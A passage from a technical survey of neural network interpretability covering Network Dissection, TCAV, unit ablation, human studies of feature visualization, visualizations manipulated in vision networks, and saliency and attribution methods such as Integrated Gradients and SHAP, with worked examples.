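| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

They called the automatic labels comparable to human ones in the highest layer. That seems generous, since raters rejected 29% of them, even though people had already found these units easy to describe. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, November 2017) broke the figures down by type of label. In layer 5 the raters accepted 86% of the automatic scene labels and 75% of the object labels, but only 39% of the texture labels, compared with 96% of the human texture descriptions. The method is therefore weakest on texture labels, the kind that the Distill article proposed for unit 143.

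Bau and colleagues counted how many different concepts had at least one detector in each layer. The deepest network they tested had the most, and networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which is reassuring because it never sees colour in its input.

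A unit can't score well on a concept that is missing from Broden. It also gets only one label, however many things it responds to. One detector in a GoogLeNet trained on scenes responded to horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. The unit for cats, foxes and cars that Olah and colleagues found would get one label at most. A network can therefore have many detectors without each one detecting only one thing.

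### Units and random directions

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that random combinations of units looked as easy to interpret as single units, and concluded that the information is in the layer as a whole rather than in its individual units. If so, there is no reason to study single units rather than arbitrary mixtures of them. Bau and colleagues could compare the two with a score instead of by eye.

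Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of AlexNet, which replaces the units' activations with mixtures of them. For example, rotating two units with activations $a$ and $b$ by 45 degrees gives $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(b-a)/\sqrt{2}$. The rotation loses no information, and the next layer can undo it and compute exactly what it did before. They applied a random rotation to all 256 channels of the last convolutional layer, so each new direction mixed all of the old channels, with weights of around 1/16. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

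Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number fell in both. They also retrained the upper layers of a scene network twice, reaching 51.9% accuracy with the original channels as input and 51.7% with rotated ones. A network can evidently be about as accurate whether or not its units match concepts that people have names for.

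The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the photographs that activated each direction most strongly. Zhou and colleagues showed a mixed direction whose top photographs consistently contain heads, but which scores lower than a single unit over the whole data set. A direction's top photographs can look coherent even when it responds less strongly to many other things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues took a position in between, describing their own experience as "broadly consistent with both results".

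The rotation experiment shows that single units match human concepts better than random mixtures do. It doesn't show whether a well-chosen combination would match better than single units, and Bau and colleagues expected many concepts to match combinations of several units. How well units match concepts also depends on training. When they added batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, the number of detectors dropped considerably while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. They suspected that the rescaling makes it easy for a network to rotate its own layers as it learns.

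### TCAV: concepts as directions

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which starts from a concept chosen by the user and looks for a matching direction in the network's activations. To study stripes, the user collects pictures of striped things, 30 in some of the experiments, and a set of random pictures. The user runs both sets through the network and fits a linear classifier that separates their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector, $v$, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

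The next step is to find out whether stripes affect a category such as "zebra". If $f(x)$ is the layer's activations for photograph $x$, and $h$ is the zebra score as a function of those activations, the sensitivity is the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

If $S(x)$ is positive, a small step in the direction of stripes raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive.

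For example, a layer might have two units and a stripe vector of $(0.8, 0.6)$. For four zebra photographs, the gradients of the zebra score might be $(2, 1)$, $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(3, -2)$. The sensitivities are 2.2, 0.2, −0.2 and 1.2. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The photograph with a sensitivity of 0.2 counts as much as the one with 2.2, because the TCAV score measures only how often stripes raise the zebra score, not by how much.

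Any set of pictures will produce some vector, even a set chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore refitted the classifier many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They kept a concept only if a t-test showed that the scores differed from 0.5 on average. If $n$ runs have a mean of $m$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{m - 0.5}{s / \sqrt{n}}$$

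Ten runs with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.1 give a $t$ of 7.9, which is very strong evidence of an effect. Ten runs with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.3 give a $t$ of 0.5, which is no evidence. But with 500 runs, the same mean and standard deviation give a $t$ of 3.7, and the concept passes the test. The test is good at rejecting meaningless vectors, but a concept can pass it with a very small effect. It also can't detect badly chosen concept pictures, because every run uses the same ones.

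In two widely used networks, red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and huskies for dogsleds. These results are plausible, but a reader would have believed them without the test. To check the vectors themselves, Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, and pinstripes came first. They also synthesized images to maximize each vector and saw the expected concept in them, but this check again relies on judging by eye. Their better evidence comes from an experiment where they knew the approximate answer, and the TCAV scores followed it closely.

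Unlike Network Dissection, TCAV doesn't need labelled pixels, and it measures a concept's effect on the network's output. But both methods can test only concepts that someone has thought of, so they will miss any pattern the network relies on that nobody has a word for.

### Whether the readable units matter

A unit can match a concept perfectly and still have no influence on what the network does. One way to test for influence is to change the unit's value and see whether the network behaves differently.

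In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) at OpenAI trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, which is usually one character, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. They then used the network's 4,096 units to classify reviews, and found that a simple threshold on one unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all the units together. When they held this unit at +1 or −1 while the network was writing, it produced positive or negative reviews respectively, although the negative ones sometimes included a positive sentence.

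This is strong evidence about the "sentiment neuron", because the labelled reviews and the intervention support the same conclusion. It is weak evidence about the other 4,095 units, because the researchers noticed this one for being very useful in a task that already interested them.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, looked at units in general. They deleted units by fixing their activation at zero, and measured how much worse the network became. They wanted to know whether the units that respond mainly to one category, which are the easiest to interpret, are also the ones that matter most. They defined a unit's class selectivity as

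$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for its favourite category and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 6 for ostriches and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage deleting it would do. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between the two was 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, so deleting the more selective units tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, deleting selective units did no more damage than deleting the others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units, or synthesizing the input that most activates a single unit, may be misleading.

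The warning is fair, but they measured selectivity only for categories, not for features, as they pointed out themselves. A perfect fur detector that averaged 1 on 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and 0 on the rest would have a selectivity of 0.67. A perfect edge detector that was equally active for every category would have a selectivity of 0, even though it would be easy to interpret and probably important. This may partly explain why most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, where edge detectors are common.

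Deletion also measures only what a unit adds to the others. If two units serve the same function, deleting either one may do almost no harm, even though deleting both would do harm. A unit's measured importance also depends partly on how the researcher removes it. Fixing a unit at its average activation did more damage than fixing it at zero.

### What people can predict from the pictures

If an optimized image shows what a unit responds to, someone who has seen it should be able to predict the unit's behaviour on a new photograph. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to test this for units in the middle of a network. Participants saw images that excited a GoogLeNet channel strongly and images that excited it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs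 excited it more, so guessing would be right half the time.

The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with images made by the Distill method and 92% of the time with photographs from the data set. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with the photographs. With no images, their accuracy was close to chance. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline and hadn't expected them to help more than the Distill images.

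A second experiment with 23 people had the same outcome, with 72% for optimized images and 91% for photographs. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. Results also did not differ significantly between randomly chosen channels and ones picked for being easy to interpret. This somewhat eases the concern that published visualizations show only the best cases, at least for this task.

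The photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the questions were also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues answered this objection by saying that people mostly want explanations of how a network handles natural images. That is a good reply for anyone choosing a tool, but it means the experiment measures how useful the images are, not how faithfully they show what a unit responds to. An optimized image could show exactly what excites a unit and still be hard to interpret, and several participants did find the optimized images tiring to work with.

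Zimmermann and colleagues designed their 2021 experiment to test the argument in Distill that optimized images isolate what causes a unit's response. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. The square was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. People had to say which copy excited the unit more.

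| Experiment | Participants | Optimized images | Photographs | No images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues: choose between two photographs | 10 | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021: choose between two covered copies | 323 crowd workers and 2 experts | 68% | 66–67% | 60% |

People who saw no images still did better than chance, presumably because they could guess that a unit responds to the main object. A simple rule of leaving the main object uncovered scores 63%. The images added only about eight percentage points over common sense alone, and the optimized ones had no real advantage over photographs. The two experts, who had designed the task, did only slightly better than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

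Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that none of the newer networks they tested was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. They repeated the task of choosing between two photographs with more than 1,900 people and 767 units from nine networks. People answered about 80% correctly when the examples they saw were photographs, and fewer when the examples were optimized images, in every network for which the team made both. Researchers had mostly tuned the visualization method on GoogLeNet, which could put the other networks at a disadvantage, so the team adjusted its main settings automatically for each network.

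The team then made the task harder for two of the networks. Until then, the photographs in each question had been the ones in ImageNet that activated the unit most and least. With slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy dropped sharply, and it was close to chance when people were given optimized images. This is the most damaging result in the three papers, because most photographs a network processes are far from the extremes for a given unit, and the optimized images gave people almost no help even a short distance from those extremes.

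### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues found two ways to change a network so that its visualizations were wrong but its behaviour on photographs stayed the same.

Their first method adds a small circuit of extra units. Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ responds to donuts. The aim is a new unit, $A$, that responds to feathers in photographs but looks like a donut detector in a visualization. The trick is to add a classifier, $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. This is an easy distinction to learn, because optimization starts from noise and never passes through anything that looks like a photograph. With a large constant $k$, one can write the circuit as

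$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F - k(1 - E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

If $k$ is 100 and a photograph of a feather gives $F = 8$, $D = 1$ and $E = 1$, then $B$ is 0 and $C$ is 8, so $A$ is 8, the same as the original feather unit's output. During a visualization $E$ is 0, so $C$ is 0 and $A$ equals $D$, which means that gradient ascent on $A$ produces an image of a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer. They could replace each unit's visualization with another unit's, or replace them all with the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the added classifier was right 99.49% of the time.

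The second method, which doesn't need a classifier, relies on the fact that optimized images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does. The researchers added filters that stay at zero for every photograph in the training set and switch on only at these unusually high activations, where they take over the visualization. In one layer of a 50-layer network, all 512 units then produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

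Someone has to tamper with a network to do this, and Geirhos and colleagues said that this may rarely be plausible. It would matter if, for example, a company wanted to hide something from a regulator who relied on visualizations. For ordinary research, it matters more that a network can perform well on photographs and still produce misleading visualizations.

They therefore looked for a similar gap in an unaltered GoogLeNet. They chose the last layer, where each unit stands for a known category, and compared the activations that different images produce in the layers below. On their similarity scale, two photographs of the same category score 1, and photographs of different categories score 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, a category's optimized image scored close to 0 against its photographs. In those layers, a cat visualization was about as similar to a cat photograph as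 a pizza photograph was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Some of this gap is unsurprising, since nobody expects a synthetic image to match the colours and edges of a photograph. But the gap extends into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects, where a good visualization of a cat should have something in common with a photograph of one. The test covers only the images for whole categories, so it doesn't directly show that the pictures of middle-layer units, such as unit 143, have the same problem.

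Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such method can guarantee. Suppose someone knows exactly which inputs excite a unit most and least, and how strongly the unit responds to each. If they guess that its response to another input is midway between those two responses, they will be wrong by at most half the range. For an arbitrary neural network, no method of reading the visualizations can guarantee a better prediction, or even guarantee to tell whether the response is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

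For example, suppose two units each take inputs $a$ and $b$, both between 0 and 1. One computes $0.9a + 0.1b$ and the other $0.1a + 0.9b$. Both units reach their maximum of 1 when $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and their minimum of 0 when both are 0, so their visualizations are identical. But when $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the first outputs 0.9 and the second 0.1. Real units are far more complicated. Of the kinds of function in the paper's main list, only constant functions and straight lines in a single input allow exact prediction.

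The theorems show that visualizations aren't guaranteed to be reliable, but not that they usually mislead. For any unit, another possible unit has the same extremes and behaves very differently in between, but the proof doesn't establish how often training produces such pairs. It also assumes that the researcher sees only the two extremes. Olah and colleagues recommended looking at several different optimized images together with real photographs, which gives the researcher more information than the theorems assume.

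### The case for optimized images

People in these experiments predicted units' responses better with optimized images than with no images, so the optimized images contain some information. But photographs are easier to obtain and usually work at least as well. In the 2021 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, people who saw a mixture of the two did no better than people who saw only one kind.

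The better argument for optimized images is that they can suggest ideas that the other methods can't. Network Dissection chooses from a fixed list of labels, and TCAV requires the user to have a concept in mind already. Photographs are limited to what happens to be in the data set, while optimization can produce something that isn't. *Feature Visualization* also points out that researchers can use optimization to find how an image would have to change to excite a second unit as well, or to follow a feature as it develops during training. None of the three human experiments measured how well the images serve these purposes.

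Geirhos and colleagues reached a similar view despite their results. They called visualizations useful and advised researchers to use them for exploration but not confirmation. They also recommended looking at photographs from the data set, but warned that someone with access to a network can manipulate those too.

Following this advice, a researcher would treat "fur" as a guess about what unit 143 responds to. They could measure how much the unit's activation overlaps with labelled fur, including in photographs that activate it only moderately, and then paint over the fur to see whether the activation falls. Deleting the unit would separately test whether the network needs it to recognize dogs.

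## Saliency methods derived from gradients and axioms

Researchers could use labelled photographs to test what a unit responds to, but they had no labels for how much each pixel mattered to a network's decision. They mostly designed saliency methods to fix faults they could see in existing maps. Some maps were noisy, some looked the same for "cat" and "dog", and some gave no importance to things that plainly mattered. In 2017 two groups instead wrote down properties that importance scores ought to have, and looked for the method that satisfied them all.

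### The plain gradient and three attempts to improve it

In the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues, a pixel's importance is its largest gradient entry, ignoring signs. If $S$ is the category's score and $I_{ijc}$ is the red, green or blue value of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, then

$$M_{ij} = \max_c \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ijc}} \right|$$

A pixel with gradient entries of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 gets an importance of 0.7. The map shows where a small change would affect the score most, but not whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

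Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted sharper pictures from a network without pooling layers. Deconvolution normally uses a record of where each pooling layer found its largest value, and without that record it produced no recognizable structure for the higher layers. The fix, guided backpropagation, changes what happens at each ReLU, the step that replaces negative values with zero, or $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. On the way back through the network, a signal reaches each ReLU from the layer above. The gradient blocks the signal if the ReLU's input was negative, deconvolution blocks it if the signal itself is negative, and guided backpropagation blocks it in either case:

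| Input to the ReLU | Signal from above | Gradient passes on | Deconvolution passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation maps were much cleaner, but they were no longer gradients of any function, and blocking negative signals discards evidence against a category. The maps also depended very little on the category. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were nearly identical.

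Grad-CAM fixes this by working in the last convolutional layer, where channels are more likely to respond to parts of particular objects. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at one of $Z$ positions and $S_c$ is the score of category $c$, each channel gets a weight equal to its average gradient, and the map is the weighted sum of the channels:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

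Suppose a channel for pointed ears has a weight of 0.5 for "cat" and a channel for snouts has a weight of −0.2. At a location where their activations are 4 and 5, the map's value is 2 − 1 = 1. At a location on the dog where they are 0 and 5, the sum is −1, which the ReLU changes to 0, so the dog does not appear in the map for "cat".

The Grad-CAM map is coarse, since each value on a 14-by-14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-by-224 image. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the map by the guided backpropagation map to recover the detail. When they used saliency maps to draw boxes around objects, Grad-CAM had a top-5 error of 46.41%, compared with 51.46% for the plain gradient on the same network. Like the 2013 contest, this test measures whether a map highlights the object, but a map can be faithful to the network without doing so.

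The third fault was noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that much of it comes from the gradient changing sharply between images that look the same to a person. They moved from one photograph to an indistinguishable copy in small steps and found that one pixel's gradient fluctuated widely along the way. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph $n$ times and averages the resulting maps:

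$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} M(x + \epsilon_t), \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad's maps looked best when the noise had a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and averaging over more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little visible difference. In a random sample of 200 images, Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient.

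Their explanation is plausible, but they acknowledged that the scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision. In that case, averaging would make the map look better but less accurate. They had no ground truth, so they judged the maps by whether the highlights fell on the object, and that test can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

### Saturation

Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad all use gradients at the photograph or close to it. They can therefore miss an input that has already had its full effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

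$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 for all larger $x$. Suppose the input is 2 and the baseline, the reference input to compare it with, is 0. Only $x$ changed, so it must be responsible for the entire increase of 1 in the output. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0. SmoothGrad barely helps. With a $\sigma$ of 0.4, or 20% of the range from 0 to 2, only about 0.6% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the gradient is 1, so the average gradient is about 0.006.

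Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrated saturation with two inputs, either of which is enough to produce the full output. When both are present, removing one does not change the output. Covering parts of an image one at a time can therefore also miss saturation, for instance if a network recognizes a dog equally well from either ear.

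A common alternative to the gradient is the gradient multiplied by the input. For a linear classifier, this gives exactly what each pixel adds to the score, which the gradient alone does not. It doesn't fix saturation, since the product is still 0 wherever the gradient is 0. Smilkov and colleagues also pointed out that if black has the value 0, a black pixel always gets 0 in the map, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

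Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, also divides up the output itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output as the total relevance and pass it back one layer at a time, keeping the total the same. If unit $k$ has relevance $R_k$, it passes to each unit $i$ below it a share in proportion to what $i$ contributed:

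$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight between the two. If $R_k$ is 6 and two units below contributed 4 and −1, they receive 8 and −2.

Shrikumar and colleagues noted that the original rules, leaving aside adjustments for numerical stability, amount to gradient times input up to a scaling factor. Their own method, DeepLIFT, replaces the gradient with differences from a reference input. It gives every input a contribution $C_i$, and the contributions add up to the change in the output. For a ReLU or any other function with one input, its Rescale rule uses the multiplier

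$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

in place of the slope, and a chain rule combines the multipliers across layers. In the saturation example, $1 - x$ goes from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is −1/−2, or 0.5. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the multiplier for the whole network is also 0.5. The input changed by 2, which gives it a contribution of 1, as it should.

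DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in attribution. A ReLU with a bias of −10 outputs 0.001 when its input is 10.001. Gradient times input assigns zero to both the input and the bias when the input is just below 10, but at 10.001 it assigns 10.001 to the input and −10 to the bias. DeepLIFT assigns 0.001 to the input.

It is less clear how often saturation matters in practice. Shrikumar and colleagues used each method to choose up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, to erase from a handwritten digit so that the network would classify it as another digit. A version of DeepLIFT did best. Integrated Gradients, which also handles saturation, did about as well as gradient times input, so they concluded that saturation was probably uncommon in these images.

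### Integrated Gradients and the three axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they distrusted the available tests. One such test randomly changes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the network's score falls. But the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score might fall for that reason alone. Another test counts how much of the importance lies inside a box around the object, which penalizes a map for showing that the network also used the background. In either test, a bad result could be the fault of the altered data, the network or the saliency method. They proposed that the scores should satisfy three axioms:

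- **Sensitivity:** if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a score other than zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline.

Completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one feature differs, that feature has to account for the whole change.

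Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the saturation example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

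In practice, the user averages the gradient at evenly spaced points. With five points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), the gradient is 1 at two of them, and the estimate is 0.8. With 25 points, the estimate is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually gave an error below 5%. Because of completeness, users can check the error by adding up the scores.

The results for the methods so far are:

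| Method | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | Yes | No |
| Gradient times input | No | Yes | No |
| Guided backpropagation | No | No | No |
| LRP | Disputed | No | Yes, unless constants take a share |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | No | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Guided backpropagation breaks implementation invariance even in the saturation example, where the function can also be written as $x - \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$. At $x = 0.5$, guided backpropagation gives 0 for the original version, because the backward signal reaching the ReLU is negative, and 1 for the rewritten version.

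For DeepLIFT and LRP, Sundararajan and colleagues used a pair of networks with two inputs:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)), \qquad g = \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ always give the same output. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, both output 1. With a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$, but 2 and −1 for $g$. In $f$, the outer ReLU's input starts at −1, so half of its rise has no effect on the output, and the rule halves both scores. In $g$, it starts at 0, so the whole rise affects the output and the scores aren't reduced. Integrated Gradients, with the same baseline, gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

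LRP's results depend on how it treats the constant −1. If it shares relevance only among the inputs, its two sets of scores match DeepLIFT's. If the constant also receives relevance, both networks get 3 and −1, the same as gradient times input, but the two inputs' scores no longer add up to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues credited LRP with satisfying sensitivity, which is hard to reconcile with its near-equivalence to gradient times input. In the saturation example, the ReLU outputs 0 at an input of 2, so LRP has no activation through which to pass relevance back to $x$.

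The argument for implementation invariance is that training can reach either set of weights by chance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that scores that violate it may carry information about the architecture. That is a defect if the user wants to know how the output depends on the input, but someone studying how a network works inside may want this information, since $f$ and $g$ compute the same output in different ways.

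Integrated Gradients has also helped researchers find possible mistakes in networks, which they could then confirm in other ways. In a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a target such as a protein, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that atoms with different neighbours were getting identical scores. They traced this to a flaw in the architecture that made the network treat those atoms alike. In a network that sorts questions by type, the scores showed that the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question.

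### What the uniqueness claim assumes

Sundararajan and colleagues proved that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind, but their proof requires conditions beyond the three axioms. One is linearity, which means that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores. Another is that a feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero. Any method that adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input satisfies all of these conditions.

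To choose among the paths, they added a symmetry axiom, which requires that two features with identical roles and identical values get identical scores. For the function $x_1 x_2$, a straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each feature a score of 0.5. Raising $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1, because $x_1$ has no effect while $x_2$ is 0. Only the straight path gives such features equal scores for every function.

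This result covers only methods that follow a single path. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that averaging over several paths also satisfies every condition, and it can give different scores. For the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. Changing one feature at a time and averaging over both orders gives each a score of 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues considered it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. Shrikumar and colleagues called it misleading to give one input of this function all the importance, because the output depends on both. They added a second rule, RevealCancel, to DeepLIFT, partly to split the importance evenly.

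Both attributions are reasonable, but they measure different things. Assigning 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$ reflects the effect of a small increase, since raising $x_1$ slightly would raise the output and raising $x_2$ would not. An even split reflects the effect of removing an input, since setting either one to zero would make the output zero.

The proof also doesn't determine which baseline to use. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black image for photographs, because it contains no objects and the network usually gives it a score near zero. But the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, just as it does with gradient times input. Later experiments tested how much the choice of baseline changes the maps.

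### SHAP and Shapley values

The average over both orders is an example of a Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing what a group earns among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on it, treating the features as the members and the model's output as the earnings. If $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present, the score of feature $i$ is

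$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

The term in square brackets is what the feature adds to a particular combination of other features. The fraction in front weights that term so that the total is an average over every order in which the features could be added.

One of Lundberg and Lee's examples is a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has either a fever or a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, the calculation is:

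| Order | Added by fever | Added by cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 5 | −3 |
| Cough, then fever | −3 | 5 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The two scores add up to 2, the patient's sickness score.

Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP all explain an output as a sum of feature scores, and proved that only one set of scores in this form has three properties. Local accuracy means that the scores and a starting value add up to the output. Missingness means that an absent feature gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its score doesn't fall. Unlike the proof for Integrated Gradients, this one doesn't assume a path. Lundberg and Lee also gave 30 people a short story about a sickness score and asked them to divide the score between two symptoms. The most common answers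 agreed with SHAP much better than with LIME or DeepLIFT, which suggests that people share Shapley's idea of fair credit, at least in this case.

However, the theorem takes $v$ as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that SHAP's uniqueness leaves the choice of $v$ open, and that this choice affects the results. A model usually can't run with a feature missing, so someone has to decide what "absent" means. The table above assumes that an absent symptom is one the patient doesn't have. SHAP normally uses the model's average output over everyone who shares the features that are present.

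Suppose that half of all patients have a fever, half have a cough, and the two are independent. The average sickness score is then 3, and the average for patients with a fever is 3.5. For the patient with both symptoms, adding the first symptom to the calculation raises the expected score from 3 to 3.5, and adding the second lowers it to 2. Each symptom therefore gets the average of 0.5 and −1.5, which is −0.5. The scores have changed sign, although the model, the patient and the theorem are the same as before.

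Computing Shapley values exactly also takes too long for most models, because the number of combinations doubles with each added feature. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's procedure gives the same values if it weights each combination by

$$\pi(S) = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{|S|} \, |S| \, (M - |S|)}$$

where $M$ is the number of features. With ten features, a combination containing one of them has a weight of 0.1, and a combination containing five has a weight of about 0.0014. Very small and very large combinations count most, because they show most clearly what one feature does alone or what its removal does. This version needs fewer runs of the model than earlier ways of estimating Shapley values. For photographs, users still have to hide groups of pixels together.

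### What the axioms leave open

An axiom can rule out some methods, but a bad method can still satisfy it. If a user needs scores that account for the whole change in the output, the saturation example rules out the plain gradient. Bach and colleagues described a bad method that satisfies their own conservation rule. It divides the output among the inputs in proportion to the size of their contributions, ignoring signs. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to an output of 2, they get 1.5 and 0.5. These scores add up correctly, but the second input appears to support the category when it actually counted against it.

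Even a method that satisfies every axiom may not answer the user's question. In one example, a model gives a patient a sickness score of 2, which would rise to 5 if the patient's cough were cured. With absence defined as not having the symptom, the cough still gets an attribution of +1, so a doctor might wrongly conclude that curing it would lower the sickness score.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this kind of problem is general. They considered questions about what happens when one feature changes near its current value. Would a higher income help or hurt a loan application? Does an X-ray classifier respond to a watermark? Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

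- The method is complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP are. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside that range.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any given way near the input and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

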